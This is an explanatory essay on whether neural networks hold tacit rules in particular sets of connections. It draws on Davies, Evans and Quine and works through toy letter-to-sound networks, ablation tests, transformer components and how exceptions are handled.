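# Do neural networks hold tacit rules in particular sets of connections?

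## What it means for a network to have a rule it does not state

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another along connections of different strengths. Its designers supply examples of a task rather than rules for doing it, and a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. A trained network can turn English spelling into sound, or continue a sentence grammatically, much as a system that followed rules would, yet no statement of a rule appears anywhere in it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether such a network has the rules in some unstated form or its outputs merely agree with them.

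Martin Davies, a philosopher of mind and language, proposed a test for tacit knowledge of a rule in his 1990 paper *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* ("connectionist" is the older term for research that models the mind with neural networks). On his account, a system knows a rule tacitly only if one internal state or mechanism helps to cause every transition from input to output that the rule covers, so behaviour that matches the rule is not enough.

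### Two readers who pronounce everything alike

In a 2015 encyclopedia entry on explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge, Davies illustrates the idea with a small reading task that uses three-letter strings. Each string starts with one of five consonants, has one of five vowels in the middle and ends with one of five consonants, which gives 125 strings. A letter always has the same sound in a given position, so fifteen letter-sound rules, five for each position, fix the pronunciation of every string. One of these rules might be that an initial B stands for /b/.

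Two imaginary readers, Syst and List, have mastered the task. Syst uses the fifteen rules. To read BIN, Syst finds a sound for each letter and puts the three sounds together. List has learned 125 separate facts, one for each string, and recalls the sound of BIN as a whole. As long as nothing changes, we can't tell them apart by testing their pronunciation, because both always answer correctly.

Syst and List differ in how they forget, revise and learn. Each initial consonant begins 25 of the strings. If Syst forgets the rule for initial B, Syst loses the first sound of all 25 B-strings but keeps the other 100 strings intact. If List forgets a fact, List loses only one string, so forgetting BIN leaves BUS intact. If the language changes so that initial B stands for /v/, Syst has to alter one rule, while List has to replace 25 facts. Five well-chosen strings contain all fifteen letters, so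 a learner who already splits strings into letters and sounds could in principle read the remaining 120 without having met them. A learner who works as List does would have to learn each string separately.

### Conformity and stored rules

Conformity to a rule is behaviour that matches what the rule requires, whatever produces it. Syst and List both conform to all fifteen rules. Many things that nobody would credit with knowing a rule also conform to one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations correctly describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know the equations to keep her balance.

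A network's behaviour can also conform to more than one rule, so conformity alone does not settle which rule is in question. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but it may conform equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Showing it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would test which rule describes its response. The result would narrow down the description of the network's behaviour, but it would not explain why that description holds, because it would not identify a part of the network that produces the behaviour.

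Explicitly stored rules are at the opposite extreme. A system has a rule in this sense when it contains a statement of the rule, retrieves the statement and applies it. Budding's example is Cyc, an expert system with a hand-built base of facts and rules. When such a system answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, a statement to that effect in its database is a cause of the answer, and a programmer with access to the database could find it there. A system can conform to a rule without having a stored statement that causes its answers.

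Davies put tacit knowledge between these two. It requires that something in the system cause the pattern in its behaviour, but that something need not be a statement. The psychologist Sally Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, applies his distinctions to computer models of reading aloud. She observes that, in one sense, any model that pronounces invented words plausibly shows knowledge of rules, however it works inside. A stricter sense requires a separate body of rules and a procedure that matches the input to the right one. A model without such a rule system may still have an output that depends, part by part, on components of the input, so that the letter B has its own causal role wherever it occurs. This third sense of "rule" is weaker than the strict one but requires much more than correct pronunciation.

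### Quine's challenge and Evans's answer

It is hard to show that an intermediate category has anything in it. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language although they cannot state it. Quine's argument in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* starts from a distinction between fitting and guiding. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it, but a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it.

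Quine imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. Pupils at one Danish school learn the first grammar, pupils at another learn the second, and all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit every pupil's speech, but each guides only the pupils who learned it. The pupils can recite their rules, so we can tell which grammar each one follows, but native speakers cannot state theirs. If two grammars fit everything a native speaker says, it is hard to see what could make it true that the speaker knows one and not the other. The same puzzle affects theories of meaning, which derive what each sentence means from basic assumptions, or axioms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different sets of axioms can yield the same conclusions about every sentence, so one has to ask which set the speakers know.

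The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans replied in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* with a language even smaller than Davies's reading task. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. Every sentence with the name "a" is about John, and every sentence with the predicate "F" is about being bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each name and each predicate, and a principle for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences. Quine's question is then what it would take for a speaker to know the second theory and not the first.

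Evans proposed that the speaker has a distinct disposition for each axiom, such as one to take sentences with "a" as being about John and another to take sentences with "F" as being about baldness. For each disposition, Evans required a single state of the speaker that figures in the causal explanation of the response to every sentence containing the relevant word. Without this requirement, the proposal would not distinguish this speaker from one who has memorised a hundred separate meanings, who also takes every sentence with "a" to be about John. If a disposition were only a regularity in what someone does, both speakers would have all twenty. But the memoriser's responses to the ten sentences containing "a" are explained by ten states, one for each sentence, so the memoriser lacks the disposition Evans described.

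Wright (1986) points out that, on Evans's view, the proper form of a theory of meaning depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably states of the nervous system, that constitute the speaker's dispositions. Two theories with the same consequences for every sentence are then not equally good accounts of a given speaker.

This makes the question partly empirical. After an injury, a speaker might lose all the sentences that contain a particular word, or might lose a scatter of unrelated sentences. Only the first pattern fits the theory with twenty axioms. This evidence is behavioural, so it should meet even Quine's standards, although it comes from breakdown and change rather than normal speech. It is not proof, because an injury could cause much the same errors by damaging the speaker's perception of a word while leaving knowledge of its meaning intact.

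### One cause for many transitions

Davies adopted Evans's idea and stated it as a condition on causal explanation. Several transitions from input to output may share a pattern, as do the 25 transitions from a string with initial B to a pronunciation with initial /b/. They may also share a cause, which would be a component of the system that operates in all of them and accounts for the /b/. Davies calls such a component a causal common factor. A process is causally systematic when its causal common factors match the patterns in its inputs and outputs. Syst's reading is causally systematic with respect to the fifteen rules, but List's is not, because the memory that delivers the first sound of BIN has no part in delivering the first sound of BUS.

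Causal systematicity is relative to a pattern, and a system may have it for one pattern but not another. Imagine a reader who uses five rules, one for each initial consonant, but has memorised the 25 possible endings (such as -IN and -US) as wholes. This reader has tacit knowledge that initial B stands for /b/, because the same state is used in reading all 25 strings that begin with B, but has no tacit knowledge of a rule for the vowel I, because five separate memories supply its sound, depending on the consonant that follows. We should therefore ask whether a system has a particular rule, not whether it has rules in general.

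The result of the test also depends on what counts as a component. The reader's heart and lungs are at work in all 125 transitions, as is the power supply in a computer, and the network as a whole is a common factor in everything it does. If these counted, List would pass the test too. The common factor has to correspond to the pattern, so it must account for the /b/ in the B-strings and must not play the same role for strings with other initial letters. This is easy to stipulate for a reader in a thought experiment, but a given part of a real network may contribute a little to many different outputs. It can then be hard to decide whether one has found a single component or grouped several together.

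We can test whether a network has a tacit rule by intervening on it. As Budding explains, a change to a causal common factor should alter the outputs for all inputs of the relevant type, while a change inside a system that has memorised its answers should alter only one output. Syst and List differ in the same way when they forget, but here the change is deliberate. This test also offers a reply to Quine, because two systems that behave identically when left alone will respond differently to the same kind of interference.

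The common factor need not be a sentence or formula. In a simple coin-sorting machine, for example, coins roll down a track with holes of increasing width, and each coin drops through the first hole wide enough for it. The smallest hole sorts every small coin without containing a statement that small coins go in the first tray. We can still say exactly which rule the hole carries out and predict what would happen if someone widened it. Davies calls a part like this a component processor. It performs the transition that a rule describes, and the rule is built into the way the part works.

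There is also a general reason to think that some rules must be built in. A stored statement does nothing until some mechanism reads it and acts on it. Given an instruction to do Q whenever P holds, the mechanism does Q when P holds. If this procedure also existed only as a stored statement, another mechanism would have to read that statement, and so on without end. Even a computer program that lists its rules runs on hardware that simply carries out certain transitions.

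In a neural network, the obvious candidate for a component processor is a set of weighted connections. The network has no separate store of knowledge that it reads from while it works. Andrews quotes the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who say that using knowledge in such systems is "part and parcel of the processing itself". Finding a rule of this kind therefore takes interpretation. Budding points out that an observer can often read an explicit rule straight from a program or database, but can find tacit knowledge in a network only after someone has worked out what its internal structures do.

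Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, of which causal systematicity is the central one. Another, semantic description, requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. In the reading task, they represent letters and sounds. Otherwise it would make no sense to call the system's output a pronunciation, correct or incorrect. The coin sorter fails this condition unless its coins and trays are taken to represent something. Budding remarks that Davies did not spell out the condition in detail. Davies also did not extend it to the inside of the system, so the causal common factor need not represent anything.

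The remaining condition, syntactic structure, links the meanings of the inputs to the causes inside the machine. Physical parts do not respond to meanings as such, so if one mechanism is to process every string that begins with B, those strings must share a physical property that triggers it. A property is "syntactic" in this sense, which is unrelated to grammar, if all inputs of one kind share it and it determines how the system processes them. In the sorter, this property is the coin's diameter. In a reading network, it could be the activity of one particular input unit whenever the first letter is B.

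The condition is easy to meet with 125 tidy strings but harder to meet with ordinary language. In a toy example from Budding, a network has to answer "Paris" to many differently worded prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower. All of those prompts would have to share some property that no prompt about the Brandenburg Gate has. Davies himself doubted that networks with distributed codes, described below, have such properties.

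### Whether this counts as knowledge

Several philosophers deny that states of this sort count as knowledge. Someone who knows something can ordinarily say it when asked, or at least understand a sentence that expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ruth, an English speaker who knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked. She may also tacitly know a theory of the meanings of English sentences, but she cannot think about its content or tell anyone what it is. Many accounts of knowledge also require justified true belief, and a person cannot easily believe a principle without the concepts needed to formulate it.

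Evans held that tacit knowledge is a different kind of state from belief. A belief can be used for any number of purposes. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a neighbour about it, or infer that the soup is unsafe. Tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule is used only in speaking and understanding the language, and it does not combine with the speaker's beliefs to produce new ones.

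Davies accepts these contrasts and listed three of them in a 1989 paper. What a person tacitly knows is inaccessible to consciousness, involves concepts that the person possesses only tacitly, and is cut off from inference to the other things the person knows. He replies that these contrasts show that tacit knowledge is unlike belief but do not affect its role in explanation. Syst and List differ in the causes of their reading, and attributing a rule to Syst records that difference. The same question about causes arises if a critic prefers another word for the state.

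The reply seems sufficient for the study of networks, provided that nobody then returns to the everyday meaning. Evidence that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule in Davies's sense is evidence about its causal organisation. Any claim that the network believes or understands something would need separate arguments, and Budding explicitly leaves such stronger claims aside.

### Units, weights and training

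To look for causal common factors in an actual network one has to know what its parts are. A unit is an element with a level of activity, which is a number. Units send their activity to other units along connections, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies whatever passes along it. If the units that feed into a given unit have activities a₁, a₂ and so on, and the connections have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the total input to that unit is

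net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

In the simplest design, the unit has a threshold θ. Its activity is 1 (on) when its total input is greater than θ, and 0 (off) otherwise. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.6. If the threshold is 1, the unit comes on only when both inputs are on, because one input contributes 0.6 and two contribute 1.2. If the threshold is 0.5, either input is enough. The unit thus carries out "both" or "at least one" without containing a statement of either, just as the coin sorter carries out its rule. Most trained networks use a smooth curve instead of a sharp threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.

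Networks usually arrange their units in layers. The input layer receives the problem, the output layer gives the answer, and any layer between them is a hidden layer. Some tasks are impossible without a hidden layer. Suppose an output unit should come on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the inputs connect directly to it, each weight must be greater than θ, but the sum of the two weights must not be. The unit must also stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. But two weights that are each greater than θ add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so no weights can meet all these requirements. A hidden layer solves this with one unit that detects "at least one" and another that detects "both". The first connects to the output unit with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. With a threshold of 0.5, the output unit then comes on only when exactly one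 input is on.

Nobody needs to choose such weights by hand. In training by error correction, the network receives an example and produces an output, and the training program compares the output with the correct answer. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a connection that leads straight to an output unit, a common formula is

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input activity.

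If the output is 0.3 but should be 1, the input unit's activity is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight increases by 0.07. Connections from inactive inputs do not change. Hidden units have no correct answer to compare with, so a method called back-propagation uses calculus to find how much each earlier weight contributed to the error. Examples that activate the same input unit adjust the same connections, so a regularity shared by many examples can end up in one part of the network without anyone having put it there.

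A network need not hold each rule in a particular set of connections, however. In a local code, each unit stands for one item, such as one letter in one position. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. Distributed codes need fewer units, since ten on-off units can stand for only ten items in a local code but can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. They also tend to generalise, because similar items can have similar patterns. But the weights of a single unit seldom correspond to a single rule. A weight that helps to produce /b/ may also affect the sounds of many strings without a B, which makes it much harder to find one component with one job.

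The most direct way to search is ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a network and observing which behaviour changes. In a network organised like Syst, there should be a part whose removal disrupts only the first sound of the 25 B-strings. In one organised like List, a look-up table with a separate mechanism for each input, each removal should affect only one string. The method has known weaknesses. A part may be necessary for a behaviour merely because it passes on a signal that other parts need to produce it. And if two parts do the same job, removing one may change nothing, although both normally contribute. In a stronger experiment, the researcher alters a part so that the network gives a specific new answer, such as /v/ for initial B, and checks that the change appears in all 25 cases and nowhere else.

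### The parts of a transformer

Large language models, which predict how a text will continue, are neural networks with a design called the transformer. Their units and weights work as before, but their layers have specialised tasks.

A transformer receives text as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A common word is often a single token, so the model receives no separate input for its letters, whereas a reader of the 125 strings receives each letter separately. The embedding layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. During training, tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to acquire similar vectors, so words with related meanings lie close together when the numbers are treated as coordinates. In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs,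 and later layers adjust that vector to the context.

These later layers are stacked in blocks, each of which Budding describes as an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. At each position it computes a score for every token up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those tokens. If the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention can bring information about "Eiffel" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It is itself a small network, with a hidden layer between two sets of weights, and some researchers believe it supplies much of the model's stored information about the things the text mentions.

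Each layer adds its result to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and for this text "Paris" should get a high probability. Training again works by error correction, with the token that came next in the training text as the right answer. A causal common factor in such a model might be one hidden unit of an MLP layer, a set of weights, or a pattern of activity that several layers use in succession. Davies's definition allows any of these, as long as the same one operates in every case the rule covers.

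## A small network that pronounces 125 letter strings, and what exceptions do to it

Our choice of what counts as a common factor matters even in networks small enough to work through by hand. The networks below are untrained illustrations, with weights chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. They all perform the reading task that Syst and List mastered. Each string begins with B, D, F, P or T, has A, E, I, O or U in the middle, and ends with G, M, N, S or T. Initial T and final T count as different letters.

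### One connection for each rule

The simplest design, which we can call the direct network, has fifteen input units, one for each letter in each position, and fifteen output units, one for each sound in each position. Each letter unit connects to the unit for its own sound with a weight of 1, and every output unit has a threshold of 0.5. When the string is BIN, the units for initial B, middle I and final N have an activity of 1, and the other twelve input units have 0. The output units for /b/, /i/ and /n/ therefore each receive 1 and the others receive 0, so only those three come on.

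Suppose we cut the connection from B to /b/. All 25 strings that begin with B lose their first sound, so BIN comes out as "-in". The other 100 strings don't change. If we reattach the connection to the unit for /d/, BIN comes out as "din" and BUS as "dus", and again only the B-strings change. The connection, a single number, is a component processor for the rule that initial B stands for /b/.

The rule can also occupy several connections. Suppose three output units now represent the first sound by its features, one for voicing (vibration of the vocal cords), one for use of the lips (labial) and one for a brief stop in the flow of air. The sound /b/ has all three features, /d/ is a voiced stop, /p/ is a labial stop, /t/ is only a stop and /f/ is only labial. The letter B then has three connections of weight 1, one to each feature unit.

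Cutting any one of the three connections that leave B changes the first sound of every B-string. Without the connection to "voiced", BIN becomes "pin", and without the connection to "labial" it becomes "din". Without the connection to "stop", the first sound is voiced and labial but not a stop, which makes it /v/. Strings that begin with other letters don't change. The rule for B is therefore this set of three connections. The output unit for "stop" is not part of the rule, because removing it would change all 100 strings that begin with B, D, P or T.

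### One hidden unit for each string

A second network gives the same 125 answers but works as a look-up table. It has 125 hidden units between the letters and the sounds, one for each string. The hidden unit for BIN has a connection of weight 1 from each of the letters B, I and N, and a threshold of 2.5. The string BIN gives it a total of 3, so it comes on. BIS, BUN and TIN each give it only 2, so it stays off. Each string therefore switches on only one hidden unit, which sends 1 to each of the string's three sounds.

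If we remove the hidden unit for BIN, the network produces no sound for BIN but pronounces the other 124 strings as before. To make every initial B sound like /d/, we would have to move 25 connections, one from each hidden unit for a B-string. Budding notes that people commonly call this arrangement overfitting.

### What counts as one component

The contrast between these two networks seems to make the test for a rule straightforward. In a passage that Budding quotes from *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*, Davies (1990) asks whether the system has a component that "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". If it does, removing that component in an experiment should change the relevant output in all the cases the rule covers and in no others.

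The look-up network can pass if we are free to choose which connections to remove. The letter B has 25 outgoing connections, each to a different hidden unit. If we cut all of them, each of those hidden units receives an input of 2 instead of 3 and stays off, so all 25 strings that begin with B fail and no others do. Unlike in the direct network, these strings lose all three of their sounds, not just the first. A more important difference is that each of the 25 connections affects only one string, so cutting the connection to the hidden unit for BIN spoils only BIN.

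So the test needs a further condition to separate the two networks. A set of connections should count as one common factor only if each connection makes a difference in every case the rule covers. The three feature connections meet this condition, since cutting any of them changes all 25 B-strings. The 25 connections in the look-up network fail it because they are separate causes. The condition can be too strict, because two connections that duplicate each other's effect would fail it, but it fits what "common" seems to require.

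Silencing the output unit for /b/ removes the first sound of every B-string in both the direct network and the look-up network, and silencing the input unit for B disables those strings in both. These units follow from the choice of code for letters and sounds, so we can't learn from them how the network gets from one to the other. For that, we have to look between the input and output units.

The code for the letters also makes the "no others" half of the test easy to pass. When a string begins with F, the unit for initial B has an activity of 0, so its connections transmit no signal. Cutting them can't affect a string without an initial B, however the rest of the network works. Passing this half of the test is therefore weak evidence when the component is a set of connections leaving one letter's unit. It would be much stronger evidence in a network where each letter is a pattern over many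 input units.

### Two rules in the same two hidden units

A third network agrees with the first two on every string but sends B and D through a pair of shared hidden units, h₁ and h₂. These units have no threshold. Their activity is simply their total input, which can be negative. Writing B and D for the activities of the two letter units, we have

h₁ = B + D and h₂ = B − D.

The output units for the two sounds then receive

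/b/ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and /d/ = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

If the string begins with B, both hidden units have an activity of 1, so the total is 1 for /b/ and 0 for /d/. If it begins with D, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is −1, so the total is 0 for /b/ and 1 for /d/. All other letters connect directly to their sounds, and the output thresholds are still 0.5.

Neither hidden unit belongs to one rule. If we remove h₂, both sounds receive 0.5 whether the string begins with B or D. This does not exceed the threshold, so 50 strings lose their first sound. If we remove h₁ instead, the correct sound still receives 0.5, but the wrong one receives −0.5. The same 50 strings lose their first sound if the thresholds decide the output, but all 50 would keep it if the most active output unit decided the pronunciation. So the damage an ablation does can depend on how we read the output.

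This network's separate rule for B is visible in the connections leaving B, but not in the hidden units alone. B has two connections, one to each hidden unit, both with a weight of 1. Cutting both removes the first sound of the 25 B-strings and leaves the D-strings unchanged. Cutting only one still affects every B-string. If we change the weight from B to h₂ from 1 to −1, B produces the same hidden pattern as D, and all 25 B-strings begin with /d/. The rule for B is therefore as easy to isolate and rewrite here as in the direct network, provided that we work on the connections leaving B, since those leaving h₁ and h₂ serve the rules for both B and D.

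The two networks behave alike because multiplying the weights along each route through the hidden layer and adding the results gives the weights of the direct network. From B to /b/ the sum is 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1, and from B to /d/ it is 1 × ½ + 1 × (−½) = 0. The hidden layer mixes the two letters, and the next set of connections separates them again.

We can also look for the rule in the joint activity of the hidden units. The hidden pattern (h₁, h₂) is (1, 1) for B and (1, −1) for D, and these two directions are at right angles. To ablate the direction of B, we subtract from each hidden pattern the part that lies along the line through the origin and (1, 1). For a pattern (x, y), that part is ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2). The subtraction removes all of the pattern for B and leaves the pattern for D unchanged, so this ablation, too, affects exactly the 25 B-strings.

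Searching for directions can mislead, because even the look-up network has a direction that passes the test. It is the direction in which all 25 hidden units for B-strings are equally active. Removing it from the pattern for BIN lowers each of those units by 1/25, or 0.04. The hidden unit for BIN drops to 0.96 and the other 24 drop to −0.04, so /b/ receives 0.96 − 24 × 0.04 = 0 and turns off. The sounds /i/ and /n/ each still receive 0.96 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.8 and stay on. All 25 B-strings lose only their first sound, and no other string changes. But this direction only describes which hidden units connect to /b/, and removing it has much the same effect as silencing the output unit for /b/. It also fails the further condition, because BIN switches on only one of the 25 units, whereas every B-string in the mixed network uses both h₁ and h₂.

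| Network | What we remove | B-strings that change (of 25) | Other strings that change (of 100) | Does each piece matter for every B-string? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Connection from B to /b/ | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Look-up | Hidden unit for BIN | 1 | 0 | No |
| Look-up | All 25 connections leaving B | 25 | 0 | No |
| Look-up | Direction common to the B-string units | 25 | 0 | No |
| Mixed | Hidden unit h₂ | 25 | 25 | Yes |
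| Mixed | Both connections leaving B | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Mixed | Direction (1, 1) | 25 | 0 | Yes |

The directions in the mixed network separate neatly only if it has no more letters than hidden units. Suppose that F also passes through the pair, with the hidden pattern (−1, 0), and that /f/ receives −h₁. The network still works. F gives /f/ a total of 1 and the other two sounds −0.5 each, while B and D each give /f/ a total of −1. But F's direction is not at right angles to B's, so removing B's direction changes the pattern for F to (−½, ½). /f/ then receives only 0.5, which is too little to turn it on. The ablation now spoils 50 strings, although cutting the connections that leave B would still spoil only 25.

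Budding mentions this kind of overlap as a reason for caution, because causal common factors may then lack clean boundaries. In the example with F, whether the boundary is clean depends on where we look. It seems reasonable to say that the mixed network has the rule for B, since a definite set of connections is at work in all 25 cases and we can change it without disturbing the others. But the network does not keep the rule separate from its other rules at every stage.

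### Strings that training leaves out

The direct network and the look-up network also differ in what they can learn from part of the list. Before training, a hypothetical direct network would have connections from all fifteen letters to all fifteen sounds, with every weight at 0. The training program would apply the error-correction formula until each output unit's total reached its target, which is 1 for the right sounds and 0 for the rest. The training strings would include BIS, TIN and TIS but not BIN.

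In a network without hidden units, the total at any output unit is a sum of contributions from single letters. The letters of BIN are those of BIS and TIN together, minus those of TIS, so for every output unit

total for BIN = total for BIS + total for TIN − total for TIS.

This gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for initial /b/, 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for initial /t/, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for /i/, and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for final /n/. Any set of weights that fits the three training strings exactly will therefore also make the network pronounce BIN correctly.

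A few examples are not always enough. The five strings BAG, DEM, FIN, POS and TUT contain each letter once, but the direct network, unlike Syst, does not start out matching letters with sounds by position. Because B, A and G are always active together, the formula raises their connections to /b/ equally until each has a weight of 1/3. The connections from F, I and N to each sound of FIN also reach 1/3. When BIN appears for the first time, /b/ receives only 1/3, from B, while /f/ receives 2/3, from I and N. The sounds /i/ and /n/ also receive 2/3, so the network pronounces BIN as "fin".

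The five strings would be enough if the network's only connections ran from initial letters to initial sounds, from vowel letters to vowel sounds, and from final letters to final sounds. The connection from B to /b/ could then acquire its weight without competition from A and G. But by choosing those connections, the designer would have supplied part of what the network seemed to learn.

Training cannot help the look-up network in this way. Suppose its hidden units are already in place and training only adjusts the connections from them to the sounds. The hidden unit for BIN is never active during training on the other 124 strings, so its outgoing weights stay at 0 and the network produces no sound for BIN.

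A small change in the thresholds alters this. Suppose that each hidden unit comes on when at least two of its three letters match, that each trained unit still sends 1 to its own sounds, and that the output is the most active sound in each position. BIN now switches on the hidden units for twelve similar strings. Eight of them begin with B (four share its vowel and four its final letter), so /b/ receives 8. The other four are DIN, FIN, PIN and TIN, so /d/, /f/, /p/ and /t/ receive 1 each. The same arithmetic gives the right vowel and final consonant, so the network pronounces BIN correctly without having been trained on it.

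Yet no hidden unit in this version is a common factor for all the B-strings. The unit for BUS, for example, is active for nine of them: BUS, the four others that begin with BU-, and the four others that begin with B and end with S. It is also active for DUS, FUS, PUS and TUS, where other units outweigh its support for the B sound. Removing it changes no pronunciation, because the other active units still give every correct sound a clear lead. Correct answers to new strings can therefore come from overlap with many stored examples, so they are not sufficient evidence of a rule in Davies's sense.

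### One exception

So far every string has been regular. Now suppose that BAM is pronounced with an initial /d/, while the other 24 B-strings still begin with /b/. The direct network can handle this exception without a hidden unit by using the other letters. The unit for /b/ takes a weight of 3 from B, −1 from A and −1 from M, and has a threshold of 1.5. The unit for /d/ takes 3 from D and 1 each from B, A and M, and has a threshold of 2.5. All other weights into these two units are 0.

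| String | Total at /b/ (threshold 1.5) | Total at /d/ (threshold 2.5) | First sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | /d/ |
| BAN | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | /b/ |
| BEM | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | /b/ |
| FAM | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | /f/, from its own unit |
| DEN | 0 | 3 | /d/ |

The same weights work for all 125 strings. Of the 25 strings that begin with B, 16 contain neither A nor final M and give /b/ a total of 3, and 8 contain one of the two and give it 2. Only BAM, which contains both, falls below the threshold. No string beginning with F, P or T gives /d/ more than 2, and every string beginning with D gives it at least 3.

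By the ablation test, there is still a component for the rule about B. Cutting the connection from B to /b/ removes the first sound of the 24 regular B-strings and changes nothing else, since BAM still begins with /d/. The exception also lies in particular connections, two from A and M to /b/ and three from B, A and M to /d/. If we cut all five, BAM becomes regular and the other strings stay the same.

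But the connection from B no longer determines the first sound by itself, because the connections from A and M now also affect it. Weakening the connection from B, instead of cutting it, shows this. If its weight falls from 3 to 2, the sixteen strings without A or M still give /b/ a total of 2 and keep their first sound, while the eight strings with one of those letters give it only 1 and lose theirs. The 24 regular strings all depend on the connection from B, but their pronunciation also depends on how closely they resemble the exception.

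With a smooth output unit, the difference would appear even in an undamaged network. A common choice for the unit's activity is 1/(1 + e^−(net − θ)), where θ is the threshold. The unit for /b/ would have an activity of about 0.82 for BEN, 0.62 for BAN and 0.38 for BAM. BAN is as regular as BEN, but the unit responds less strongly to it because it shares a vowel with the exception.

An error-correcting program would tend to produce this kind of interaction. When a direct network that has learned the regular rule is trained on BAM with /d/ as the target, /b/ is on and should be off. The formula then weakens the connections to /b/ from all three active letters, including B. The weaker connection from B also affects BIN and BUS, and the program restores it only when other B-strings are presented again. Over many examples, the reductions that remain are in the connections from A and M.

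### Keeping the rule and overriding it

A network can also keep the original rule and handle BAM separately. We add one hidden unit to the direct network, which has a weight of 1 from B to /b/ and a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit receives 1 from each of B, A and M and has a threshold of 2.5, so it comes on only for BAM. It sends −1 to /b/ and 1 to /d/. For BAM, /b/ therefore receives 1 − 1 = 0 and /d/ receives 1. For every other string the hidden unit is off, and the network works as it did before the language changed.

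Removing the hidden unit makes BAM regular and affects nothing else. Cutting the connection from B to /b/ spoils the 24 regular strings and leaves BAM correct. These results match those for the network without a hidden unit, but the two networks respond differently when the connection is only weakened. In the network with the hidden unit, lowering the connection's weight from 1 to 0.6 has no effect on any string, and lowering it to 0.4 removes the first sound of all 24 regular strings at once, so BAN is no more fragile than BEN. With a smooth output unit and a sharp threshold on the hidden unit, BAN and BEN would also produce the same activity at /b/.

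This network is the clearer case of a rule with an exception. The connection from B sends the same signal for every B-string, including BAM, and a separate mechanism cancels its effect in BAM alone. That description would be incomplete for the network without a hidden unit, because the connections that produce the exception there also carry signals in many regular strings. For instance, the connection from A to /d/ carries a signal in all 25 strings that contain A, although it decides the outcome in only one.

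### Two exceptions

The solution without hidden units soon runs out. Suppose that BAM and BEN both begin with /d/, while BAN and BEM begin with /b/. Let b, a, e, m and n be the weights from the five letters to the unit for /b/, and let θ be its threshold. The unit has to be on for the two regular strings, so

b + a + n > θ (for BAN)

b + e + m > θ (for BEM).

It has to be off for the two exceptions, so

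b + a + m ≤ θ (for BAM)

b + e + n ≤ θ (for BEN).

Adding the inequalities for BAN and BEM gives 2b + a + e + m + n > 2θ. Adding those for BAM and BEN gives 2b + a + e + m + n ≤ 2θ. The left-hand sides are identical because the two pairs of strings contain the same letters. The two results therefore contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four inequalities.

This is the earlier problem of a unit that should come on when exactly one of two inputs is on, here with vowels and final consonants as the inputs. Taking the more active of /b/ and /d/ as the output doesn't help, because the difference between their totals is still a sum of contributions from single letters. A feature code doesn't help either, since the unit for "labial" would have to be on for BAN and BEM and off for BAM and BEN. The direct network can't produce this pattern for the same reason that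 it succeeds with new strings. Each letter contributes a fixed amount, so three strings can determine the answer to a fourth, and the network cannot make the fourth an exception.

The network can handle some pairs of exceptions without a hidden layer. If BAM and BAN are the exceptions, we can give A, M and N a weight of −1 each into /b/ and 1 each into /d/, and keep the other weights and the thresholds from the case of BAM alone. The same method works for any two B-strings that share a vowel or a final letter. The 25 B-strings form 300 pairs, and 100 of these share a letter besides B. In the other 200, exchanging the final letters of the two exceptions produces two regular strings, and the four inequalities contradict one another, so two thirds of all pairs require a hidden layer.

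With hidden units, we can handle BAM and BEN in several ways. We could give each its own hidden unit as an override and leave the connection from B to /b/ as it was. We could instead handle BEN through the weights from E and N, as in the solution for a single exception, and use one hidden unit for BAM. A full look-up table would also work, with new connections from two of its 125 hidden units. All three networks pronounce every string correctly. In the first, the connection from B still treats all the regular strings alike. In the second, weakening that connection would affect BAN and BEM before BIS. The look-up table has no component for B.

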